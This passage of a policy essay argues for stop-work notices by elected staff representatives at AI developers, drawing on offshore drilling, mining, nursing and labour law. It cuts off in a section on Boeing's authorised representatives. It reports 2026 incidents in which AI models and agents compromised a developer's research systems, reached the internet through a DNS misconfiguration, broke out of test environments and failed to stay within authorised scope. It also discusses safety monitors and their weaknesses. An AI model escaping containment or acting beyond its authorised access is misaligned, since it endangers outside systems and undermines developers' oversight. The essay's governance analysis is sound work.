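Federal safety inspectors can't close a dangerous workplace on their own authority. If the employer won't remove an imminent danger, the Labor Department has to ask a court for an order. California runs its own safety system, and its inspectors can close off an imminent hazard themselves. Until an inspector arrives, Californian workers can refuse a dangerous task, but they have no general legal right to elect a representative who can stop it for everyone.

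## How stop-work powers and worker representatives have performed in hazardous work

Hardly anyone has measured what happens when an elected representative stops a job. Accident investigators and researchers have mostly looked at company rules that let any worker halt a task, and at whether unions and safety committees reduce injuries. Studies of nurses, tyre makers and police officers cover work that is closer to AI development in one respect, because the people at risk were mostly outside the workforce.

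### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP when the well blew out on 20 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17. Of the 126 people on board, 118 worked for contractors, mainly Transocean, which owned the rig. BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which cemented the well, all had stop-work policies. Transocean's policy required every employee to interrupt an operation if that would prevent an incident.

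In 2011, the federal offshore regulator, now called BSEE, reported on its inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Every witness knew about the stop-work policies, and the crew encountered numerous anomalies that day that might have justified stopping work, but nobody did. The inquiry panel listed this failure as a contributing cause of the blowout.

Fear of management doesn't seem to have been the main reason. A month earlier, auditors from Lloyd's Register had found a robust safety culture on the rig and high trust between crews. Most of the crew felt comfortable identifying the hazards of their own jobs, but their supervisors were less sure that they could. "They don't know what they don't know," the auditors recorded. The crew's written task plans sometimes left out the major hazards.

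The panel also found no evidence that the crew were aware of the anomalies of 19 and 20 April, which seems inconsistent with its criticism of them for not stopping. Perhaps the crew saw the odd readings but didn't understand them.

BP was partly to blame for this. According to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, BP made several decisions that added risk to the cement job and did not tell Transocean about them or the growing danger. A bolder crew would still have lacked this information. Similarly, a representative at an AI developer could have the power to stop a training run but not know that another team had just removed one of its safeguards.

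Bonuses may also have been a factor. Cost-related measures determined 60% of rig employees' bonuses and safety only 20%. The panel found no evidence that bonuses directly rewarded anyone for delaying maintenance, but it thought the scheme created conflicting priorities.

After the disaster, the regulator made stop-work authority compulsory offshore. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) called this a weak substitute for involving workers in preventing major accidents. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had several objections besides the crew's limited knowledge of the hazards:

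- The rule makes stopping a responsibility as well as a right. A worker who stops a job may face criticism for the delay, and one who doesn't may take the blame for an accident. Britain and Norway put no such duty on safety representatives.
- The rule applies only to imminent danger. Offshore operators rely on several barriers against a major accident, and the Board argued that the loss of one critical barrier should be enough to stop work, even if nothing is about to explode.
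- Management appoints the person who decides when work can resume, and workers have no right to bring in the regulator if they disagree.

The point about barriers applies well to AI. If the system that monitors a model's behaviour fails during a training run, nobody may be in imminent danger, but the developer has lost one of its main protections. A representative who could stop work only when danger was imminent would probably act too late.

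The Board also recommended that offshore workers elect safety representatives. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) records that these representatives would have had the right to issue an enforceable stop-work order. The Board approved the recommendations unanimously in April 2016 but later withdrew them by three votes to one, according to Confined Space's *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*. The American offshore industry therefore never tested the arrangement.

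After a fatal explosion on a Gulf production platform in November 2012, federal investigators concluded that contractors hadn't stopped work because they were afraid of losing their jobs, according to the Chemical Safety Board. All 24 people present worked for contractors of the operator, Black Elk Energy. An elected representative with secure employment might have helped more there than on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew mainly lacked knowledge.

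### When workers do stop

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, asked focus groups of workers what helped or hindered them in stopping a job. They concluded that stopping work takes more than a worker's own willingness. Workers worried about others' reactions, their own credibility and their job security, and they disagreed with colleagues about how dangerous a task was. Support from managers and teammates made it easier to stop, as did a formal policy, because workers could cite it as their reason.

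*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes how a researcher spent three months at a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The researcher observed crews at work because what people say about stopping in focus groups may differ from what they do. The crews stopped work often, usually by handing the job to another crew with better equipment or more time. They found this easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

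Written procedures were much less effective. A crew that couldn't follow a procedure might consider stopping, but rarely did, because the next crew would run into the same problem. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies give workers another way to finish the job that the crew can arrange without asking management. They also doubt that assertiveness training is enough. Some courses for airline crews made people more willing to challenge a superior in exercises, but researchers haven't shown that such training as a whole makes flying safer.

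The study covered one company, and the researchers counted a job as a stop whenever a crew considered not finishing it as planned. Handing over a leaking pipe is a much smaller step than shutting down an oil well. Even so, the finding suggests that an engineer will find it easier to propose restarting a training run from its last saved state, with the model's network access removed, than to demand that the run end.

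### Whether representation reduces injuries

Comparing injury rates at union and non-union workplaces can give the wrong answer even when the figures are accurate. Suppose a dangerous mine has 40 serious injuries a year. Its miners form a union, which gets the number down to 30. A safer mine of the same size has no union and 20 serious injuries a year. Comparing the two mines would show 50% more injuries at the union mine, even though the union cut injuries there by a quarter.

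Workers in dangerous places have more reason to organise, which creates a selection problem when comparing injury rates in union and non-union workplaces. Hazards, a British magazine close to the unions, quotes a London School of Economics analysis which concluded that unions "gravitate towards accident prone workplaces" and then reduce injuries. In that analysis, the injury rate was 24% lower where there was a union.

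Differences in reporting can also make union workplaces look more dangerous than they are. Union members may be less afraid to report an injury, and some unions may encourage doubtful claims. Most of the studies that Alison Morantz of Stanford reviewed before doing her own found no statistically significant safety benefit from unions, and several on coal mines in the 1970s found more injuries at unionized mines.

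In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) dealt with the reporting problem by separating injuries that are hard to hide from those that are easy to miss. From 1993 to 2010, she studied 2,635 American underground coal mines, 355 of which had a union at some point, and adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity and past injuries. "Traumatic" injuries in the table are deaths and injuries with visible effects, such as fractures, burns and amputations.

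| Outcome | Union mines compared with non-union mines | Mines that gained or lost a union: years with a union compared with years without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 10% fewer, which could be chance |
| All injuries | 15% more | 21% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more | 38% more |

Union mines were probably both safer and more likely to report minor injuries, since unions are unlikely to have prevented deaths and broken bones while causing strains and sore backs. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%.

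The right-hand column should in principle be more reliable, because it compares each mine with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between mines, such as bad geology. The fall in traumatic injuries is weaker there, and it disappears when Morantz adds confidential data on geology and mining methods. She distrusts this comparison because it covers only 164 mines, and at least half of them had a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, at about the time their union status changed. Her objection is fair, but it leaves the case for unions resting mainly on comparisons between different mines. Those comparisons understate the benefit if dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, and overstate it if union miners are more experienced, which she couldn't check.

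The benefit also depended on mine size. Traumatic injuries were 30% lower at union mines in the largest quarter of the sample and about 18% lower in the next quarter, where mines averaged between 50 and 65 full-time workers. There was no clear difference in the smaller half. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to run an active safety committee. A 60-person AI laboratory would be near the bottom of the size range in which she found a benefit.

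These mines come closer than most workplaces to giving elected representatives the power to stop work. The United Mine Workers' contract with a large group of coal operators let the union's local safety committees shut down hazardous sections in extreme cases. The committees also carried out inspections, accompanied government inspectors and trained miners, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the benefit came from each activity. Traumatic injuries improved only in the late 1990s, decades after miners had gained their main legal protections. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation is that the union needed that long to train enough people, which a union official told her can take a generation.

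The British evidence on safety committees is weaker than its supporters claim. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces to examine safety committees and union-appointed representatives. *The Union Effect*, published by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, cites a 1995 study of British manufacturing as showing that employers with union safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety alone. *The relation between arrangements for health and safety and injury rates* repeated Reilly, Paci and Holl's analysis step by step, then applied it to a 1998 survey. The specific results didn't hold up in either case, so the claim that committees halve injuries is unreliable. The broader conclusion that firms shouldn't leave safety to management alone did hold up.

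Safety committees set up mainly to earn a discount may do little to reduce injuries. Since 1994 Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified committee of managers and workers 5% off their workers' compensation premiums. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) matched participating firms with similar ones outside the scheme, using records from 1996 to 2007. Injury rates fell no faster at the participating firms, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. Firms with high injury rates were more likely to join, which may have hidden some benefit, although the matching was meant to correct for that. Firms without unions were also more likely to join, so the result is weak evidence about committees backed by an independent union.

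### Harm to people outside the workforce

Nurses are a better comparison than miners for staff at an AI developer, who would mostly be protecting other people. Patients bear most of the risk in nursing, while miners who demand safer mines are protecting themselves.

Michael Ash and Jean Ann Seago (2004), in *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, found that heart-attack deaths in California hospitals were 5.5% lower where nurses had a union, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and what kind of hospital treated them. If 150 of every 1,000 heart-attack patients would otherwise die, that is about eight fewer deaths. The main weakness is that hospitals with unions may have been better for some other reason, although the result held when Ash and Seago tried to correct for this.

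Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Owen Thompson (2016) separated cause from selection better in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* by comparing Californian hospitals where a union won an election between 1996 and 2005 with hospitals where it lost. Hospitals where the union won did better on 12 of 13 patient outcomes that nursing could affect, and the largest changes came in the year the union arrived. Unions had tended to seek elections at hospitals that were getting worse, much as they seem to organise in dangerous mines. Winning and losing hospitals could still differ, for example if nurses who work well together are better at both organising and nursing.

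Neither study shows exactly how the unions helped patients. The unions may have won better staffing, reduced turnover or made nurses more willing to challenge a doctor. None of these is a stop-work power, so the studies support representation more than they support the notice.

Police unions are a warning that representation can also hurt outsiders. In 2003 a court ruling gave Florida's deputy sheriffs bargaining rights that city police officers already had. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport, 2022) compared the two groups before and after the ruling and estimated that the new rights increased violent misconduct at sheriffs' offices by about 40%. Weaker discipline benefits an officer accused of violence but not the public, whereas better staffing benefits both nurses and patients. Representation for an AI developer's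 staff could help or hurt the public, because staff would share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but many also hold shares that may rise in value when a model ships on time.

Strikes have a worse safety record than unions. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examined nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004. Patients admitted during a strike were nearly a fifth more likely to die in hospital than patients admitted to the same hospitals at other times, and readmissions also rose. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't. Strikes don't happen at random, so other problems at the hospitals may have contributed, but comparing each hospital with itself rules out the possibility that these hospitals always had higher death rates.

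During a nurses' strike, patients remain in hospital without the nurses who walked out. A stop-work notice on a training run would halt the dangerous activity while the staff stayed at work, so the deaths during the New York strikes are a poor argument against such notices. They are a better argument against a walkout by the people who watch for break-ins or monitor a model that is still running.

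Bad labour relations can also make the product more dangerous. Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, studied the Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, during a long dispute in the mid-1990s. Tyres made during the dispute failed more often than those made there before or afterwards, and more often than those from other plants. Defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company demanded concessions on pay, and again when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. The early peak came before the strike began, so inexperienced replacements can't be the whole explanation. The study covers one dispute at one factory and doesn't show which side was to blame.

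DeepMind's organisers intend their "research strike" to slow Gemini's progress, not to make it less safe. But the Firestone workers presumably didn't mean to make dangerous tyres either, and a bitter dispute at an AI developer could lead to careless testing without anyone planning it. An open notice about one named run is less likely to do this, unless management fights it so hard that it becomes a wider dispute.

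### What carries over to AI developers

The lesson that applies most directly to AI developers is that people need to understand a danger before they can stop it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had the authority to stop work and the trust of their colleagues, but other people had changed the risks of their complicated operation without telling them. Engineers at an AI developer can easily be in the same position. They may even be worse off, because the drillers knew what a blowout was, whereas AI researchers disagree about which warning signs matter.

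The miners' experience with training is less encouraging for AI staff. The miners' union had decades to teach its representatives about roof falls and explosive gas, which behave much the same from one year to the next. AI models change faster, so much of what a representative at an AI developer learns on a five-day course may be obsolete a year later. That representative would probably depend more on outside experts than a miners' representative does.

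Personal motives for stopping unsafe work are also weaker in AI development. A miner who ignores bad air may die in it, and a nurse knows the patient who suffers from her mistake. An AI engineer may never meet anyone her model harms. A global catastrophe would harm her too, but it would harm everyone else as well, so it gives her little more reason to act than a stranger has. Stop-work powers would therefore depend more on engineers' professional conscience.

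Nobody is likely to measure the benefit of representation at AI developers as Morantz did for mines. Her estimate was imprecise even with 353 deaths in the sample. Suppose five of ten frontier developers have elected representatives with a stop-work power, and that these representatives cut a developer's annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. After ten years, the five with representatives would have had fewer disasters than the other five only about 47% of the time. They would have had the same number about 35% of the time and more in the remaining 18%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a very useful power could easily look useless or harmful.

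Developers could instead count near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment without doing damage. Near misses are more common, but the count would again depend on people reporting them. Union mines recorded 35% more of the injuries that are easiest to overlook, probably because miners there were more willing to report them. An AI developer that introduced elected representatives should expect its incident count to rise for the same reason, and its board might conclude from the increase that the representatives had made the company less safe. A better measure would be incidents that outsiders can detect themselves, as Hugging Face did when it found OpenAI's models in its systems.

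## What a stop-work notice would look like at an AI developer

AI developers already halt training runs, tests and releases, but only people appointed by management or the board decide when. A stop-work notice would let an elected representative order a halt too. OpenAI has some of what such a notice would need, including on-call staff and a rule that work stops while a serious alert remains unexplained.

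### Who can halt work now

OpenAI has published the most detail about who decides whether to release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Company leaders also choose the group's members and chair.

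The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can reverse these decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives regular reports on current and future models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The Decoder reports that the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Its members also join by appointment, as the safety researcher Paul Christiano did when the Foundation added him to its board.

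Some of OpenAI's staff also have a duty to stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. The system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

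This rule is close to a stop-work power because doubt is enough to stop the work, but only the monitoring system can trigger it. If the engineer sees something in the logs that the system has missed, she can report it, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways the company detects incidents. But her report doesn't start the 30-minute clock.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who, under the 2025 version of its safety policy, had to approve important decisions to train or release models. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy left the response to alarming test results to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Staff do not elect the officer or the members of these bodies.

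The companies' policies also leave a lot of room for discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies against risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may do better in practice.

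### What OpenAI halted in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, at every stage from training to release.

| What OpenAI halted | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which models could run code or use internet tools | The discovery in July that its agents had compromised its research systems | Varied, because OpenAI cleared jobs one at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities | Two weeks |
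| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November |

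On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training jobs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It soon restored a more limited version, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems. When a large run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

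In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said that internal use of its frontier models resumed the same day, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

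According to Reuters, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported the test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI had also stopped internal use of another model before the September pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, so the company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

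Anthropic has delayed work without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

These cases show that a developer can stop expensive work for days or weeks and then restart it in stages. Management chose to stop in every case, so the cases aren't evidence that it stops whenever it should. If management overruled worried staff and let a run continue, the public would probably never hear about it.

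OpenAI hasn't said who ordered the halts, but under its framework the final decision would have been Sam Altman's or his delegate's. The same leaders interpret the rules. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and on 1 September that it had. Between those dates, OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing under stricter security and paused much of the rest. Whether that complied with the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, and no elected representative had a say in deciding that.

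A representative might also have helped decide when to restart. The Straits Times reported that in October METR and Redwood Research said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the monitoring weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. A representative could have asked for that check before the affected work resumed.

### Danger to people outside the firm

Most stop-work laws protect workers, but the worst dangers from AI would fall mainly on other people. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers may kill patients without endangering anybody at the developer. A representative could argue that a worldwide catastrophe would kill staff too, but a safety inspector would probably reject that as too remote from the work itself.

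New Zealand's test, which covers serious risk to "any other person", comes closest to filling this gap. It would probably cover an evaluation in which a model was breaking into a hospital's systems. It would be much harder to apply to a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year, because the exposure to danger must still be immediate or imminent.

France gives elected worker representatives a role in protecting the public, but no power to stop work. Under the Labour Code, a member of the social and economic committee who learns that the firm's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment must alert the employer in writing. The employer must then examine the situation with the representative and say what it will do. If they disagree, or the employer does nothing for a month, the representative can take the matter to the prefect, the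 national government's top local official.

A month is far too long for a training run. When the danger is to workers, the same code requires an immediate investigation and, if the two sides disagree, a committee meeting within 24 hours. An AI developer could adopt the public health alert but with the 24-hour deadline. It should also define the danger more broadly, because it is unclear whether a training run is a "manufacturing process", and an attack on a bank's computers may harm neither health nor the environment.

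In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it unfair to dismiss an employee, whether or not he is a representative, for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef claimed he had lost his job for refusing to cook food he considered unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public.

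An engineer who pauses a run because the model is attacking another company could use the same argument. Whether her steps were appropriate would depend partly on what she knew and what advice she could get at the time. But the law would protect only her job, so her manager could restart the run immediately.

French law lets elected representatives raise dangers to the public, and British law protects an individual who acts immediately on such a danger. Neither country's law lets a representative stop work to protect the public, so for now an AI developer would have to grant that power by agreement.

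A company could write a stop-work power into a union agreement, staff contracts or its published safety framework. The last option might have some legal force in California, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework required the company to obey a representative's stop-work notice, ignoring one might count. But the fine could be much smaller than the cost of a day's delay.

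### What the notice would contain

No developer uses the terms below. They combine the legal models with OpenAI's experience in 2026.

| What the representative may stop | What evidence is enough | What happens next | Deadline for a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The model tries to reach systems it has no reason to touch, or its monitoring fails | Engineers save the run and stop the computation | 48 hours |
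| A test environment | An agent gets out, or agents communicate when they should be separate | Staff stop the tests, preserve the evidence and warn outsiders who may be affected | 24 hours |
| Internal use of a model | The model causes harm, or nearly does, in a way the safety case didn't cover | Staff go back to an earlier model | 48 hours |
| A release | The safety case is missing, or a test result contradicts it | Customers keep the existing model | The planned release date, or 72 hours if that is later |

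The failure of an important barrier should be enough to justify a notice, as the Chemical Safety Board argued for oil rigs. The evidence column doesn't use the word "imminent" or require proof that a catastrophe is likely, because the Hugging Face break-in might have failed that test. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has suggested that the break-in caused harm on that scale.

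Before serving a notice, the representative would ask management for an explanation. For a training run or a test, management would have 30 minutes to give a convincing one, the same limit OpenAI sets for alerts. If the model was already attacking somebody else's systems, the representative could stop the work before asking.

A notice would have to bind the manager who controls the job, whereas an Australian representative's direction binds only the workers. It should name the job, the evidence and the question that management must answer. According to IT之家, OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so it could comply with a notice almost at once.

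During a stop, the systems that watch for break-ins must keep running, and the people who run them must keep working. This may become harder, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If a notice covered a model that was also defending the company's network, the representative would have to exempt that use or make sure another system had taken over.

Suppose the engineer calls the representative at two in the morning about her training run. The representative asks the manager why the model is probing the network, and the manager blames a badly configured tool but can't find the faulty setting. At half past two the representative serves the notice, and the manager saves the run's current state and stops it. If somebody finds the setting at nine and it explains everything in the logs, the representative can withdraw the notice himself, and the developer has lost less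 than seven hours.

If they still disagree, a panel of three would rule. Management would choose one member, staff would choose another, and those two would agree on a chair from outside the company. The panel members and their substitutes would need to be chosen in advance, because a company that has just received a notice can't spend a week vetting reviewers. All three members would need access to the raw evidence.

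The panel could end the stop, extend it until the company had fixed a specific problem, or let the run continue under conditions. For example, it might require the run to restart from its last saved state without network access. If the panel missed its deadline, the stop would continue until the panel ruled. Ending the stop automatically at the deadline would be cheaper, but it would reward managers who delayed handing over the logs.

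Most companies would probably insist on letting the board overrule the panel. That would be tolerable if the board had to give the representative its reasons in writing before work resumed. Directors would then have to take personal responsibility for continuing the work, and would know that their reasons might become public after an accident.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A general formula extends the data centre calculation to AI work. Suppose a stop costs *c* dollars a day and lasts *d* days, so the total cost is *c* × *d*. If the work continues, it will do harm worth *H* dollars with probability *p*. The stop would avert a share *e* of that harm, so its expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *H*. The costs and benefits are equal when

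*p\** = (*c* × *d*) / (*e* × *H*)

and the stop is worth its cost whenever the probability of harm is higher than *p\**.

The share *e* is less than one because the panel may miss the fault, or the same harm may happen later in another run. The table assumes that a stop costs $10 million a day and averts half the harm. Both figures are invented. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing had a competitive cost, but it has published no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is a separate expense from the pause.

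| Length of the stop | Break-even probability if the harm is $1 billion | Break-even probability if the harm is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4% | 0.02% |
| 11 days, as at OpenAI in September | 22% | 0.11% |
| 14 days | 28% | 0.14% |

The $1 billion column matches the damage threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. The other column is based on the company's older preparedness framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage.

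If the harm would be $1 billion, waiting two weeks for a ruling instead of two days raises the chance of harm needed to justify a stop from 1 in 25 to more than 1 in 4. Few warning signs in a log will be strong enough evidence of a risk that high.

Ruling faster helps only if the panel can still find the problem. If ruling in one day instead of two halved the share of harm averted, the break-even probability would still be 4%. OpenAI needed 11 days to test and repair its systems in September. The panel should therefore decide quickly whether the work can resume safely, and leave the full investigation until later.

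The calculation also means that most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. If the chance of harm is 4%, 24 out of 25 stops would interrupt work that would have done no damage. If a company judged its representatives by how often they turned out to be right, they would learn to wait too long before stopping work.

At $200 billion, the formula isn't much use for individual decisions. A two-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000, but nobody can tell from a log whether the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. The notice therefore relies on facts people can check, such as whether the model got out of its test environment. The formula is more useful for deciding how much to spend on a panel available at night.

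### Objections to the notice

No American agency has inspectors who can visit an AI developer at short notice, read the logs and rule on a stop. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it notified the White House voluntarily, a White House official told Axios. The panel would have to do the inspectors' job, and the best candidates for it may already work for outside assessors such as Apollo Research or METR.

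The panel's reviewers wouldn't be fully independent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that auditors who work by voluntary agreement are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She suggested that government should at least certify these auditors, and that legal protections could guarantee their access. Until that happens, letting staff choose one member of the panel would make it harder for the company to fill it with friendly reviewers. A staff-chosen member is a weaker safeguard than a public inspector, but better than leaving the decision to management alone.

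There is also no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so companies are improvising, according to Toner. Two good researchers could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is deceiving them, and a panel of three wouldn't settle that in 48 hours. But the panel could find out whether the monitoring was on, whether agents had communicated across a boundary and whether anybody could explain the model's behaviour. The notice should be limited to questions like these. Disagreements about the theory would go to consultation, where representatives could argue their case but not stop the work.

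That limit leaves out some dangers that build up slowly. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, InfoCom reports. No single day of training makes the difference, so a representative who waits for an emergency may never find the right moment to act. One of OpenAI's own rules also takes effect slowly. The company would halt development if AI began producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, or about four weeks, and kept up that pace for several months. By then the company might have built three more generations. The framework also has an earlier warning sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but people may disagree about when an agent has reached that level.

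Representatives could deal with slow dangers at fixed checkpoints. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company and its staff could agree in advance on the minimum share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors must catch, for example 95%. If the monitors caught less, the representative could block the next stage without having to show that harm was imminent. This works only for dangers that people have anticipated and can measure. For others, an improvement notice or a public argument may be the best staff can do.

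Managers will also worry that representatives could use a safety notice to pursue other causes. For example, a representative who wanted higher pay could exaggerate a warning sign just before a big release. The panel should expose most such attempts within days, and the company could seek the representative's removal for abusing the power, as Australian employers can.

Military work, which DeepMind's organisers oppose, is a harder case because the people at risk are outside the firm too. If the notice covered every serious harm to outsiders, a representative could use it to stop a lawful government contract, and the panel would have to rule on a war. Very few companies would sign such an agreement.

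The notice would work better if it covered only models that behave in unauthorised ways and safeguards that fail. Staff could still oppose a military contract through bargaining, a right to refuse or a strike. This limit would disappoint DeepMind's organisers, and a union might reasonably demand something on military work in return. But the narrower notice would be much easier to agree on, because even managers who want to sell to armed forces don't want their models breaking into other companies.

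## How commercial pressure affects representatives' decisions

Representatives with the power to stop a training run, and good evidence for stopping it, may still not serve a notice. Managers who fear falling behind a rival will resist a stoppage. Representatives also depend on the company for their pay, and most of the colleagues who elected them own its shares.

### Pressure on managers

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, the company replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls nonbinding. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if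 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the essay. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic's managers may sincerely have believed that pausing would hand the lead to a less careful company and make everyone less safe. A representative would find that argument harder to answer than a purely commercial one, because it uses the safety concerns that would justify stopping as reasons to carry on.

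Anthropic has since become a listed company. The offering closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those, according to terms Anthropic (2026) published two days earlier, so the company raised roughly $92 billion before costs. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

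Anthropic's other shareholders can't force faster development by outvoting the founders on ordinary matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, however many shares the company issues.

The company's bills may matter more. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or between $120 million and $180 million a day. Anthropic can't cancel most of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing that slower growth could strain Anthropic's finances and raise the risk of default, because customers pay for what they use while many of these costs are fixed. Managers who receive a stop-work notice will know about this risk.

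Stopping a training run doesn't stop sales, and engineers can often use the idle chips for other work. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it sold any shares to the public, so it can easily afford a stop of a few days. Managers instead fear releasing the next model late.

Anthropic's own statements differ on how far it would slow down for safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety, and wrote that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". thezvi reads the filing as committing the company to admit outside evaluators, but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. Amodei's decision to delay the next model's training counts in favour of his promise,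 but he made that decision himself, whereas a stop-work notice would come from a representative.

OpenAI may face the same pressure later. Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, and he and other executives have pointed to 2027, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026).

### Pressure on the representative

Boeing's "authorised representatives" are probably the closest existing example of employees who can hold up their employer's product to protect outsiders. They are Boeing engineers who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, and can withhold approval. Boeing pays them, and passengers bear most of the risk if the engineers get it wrong.

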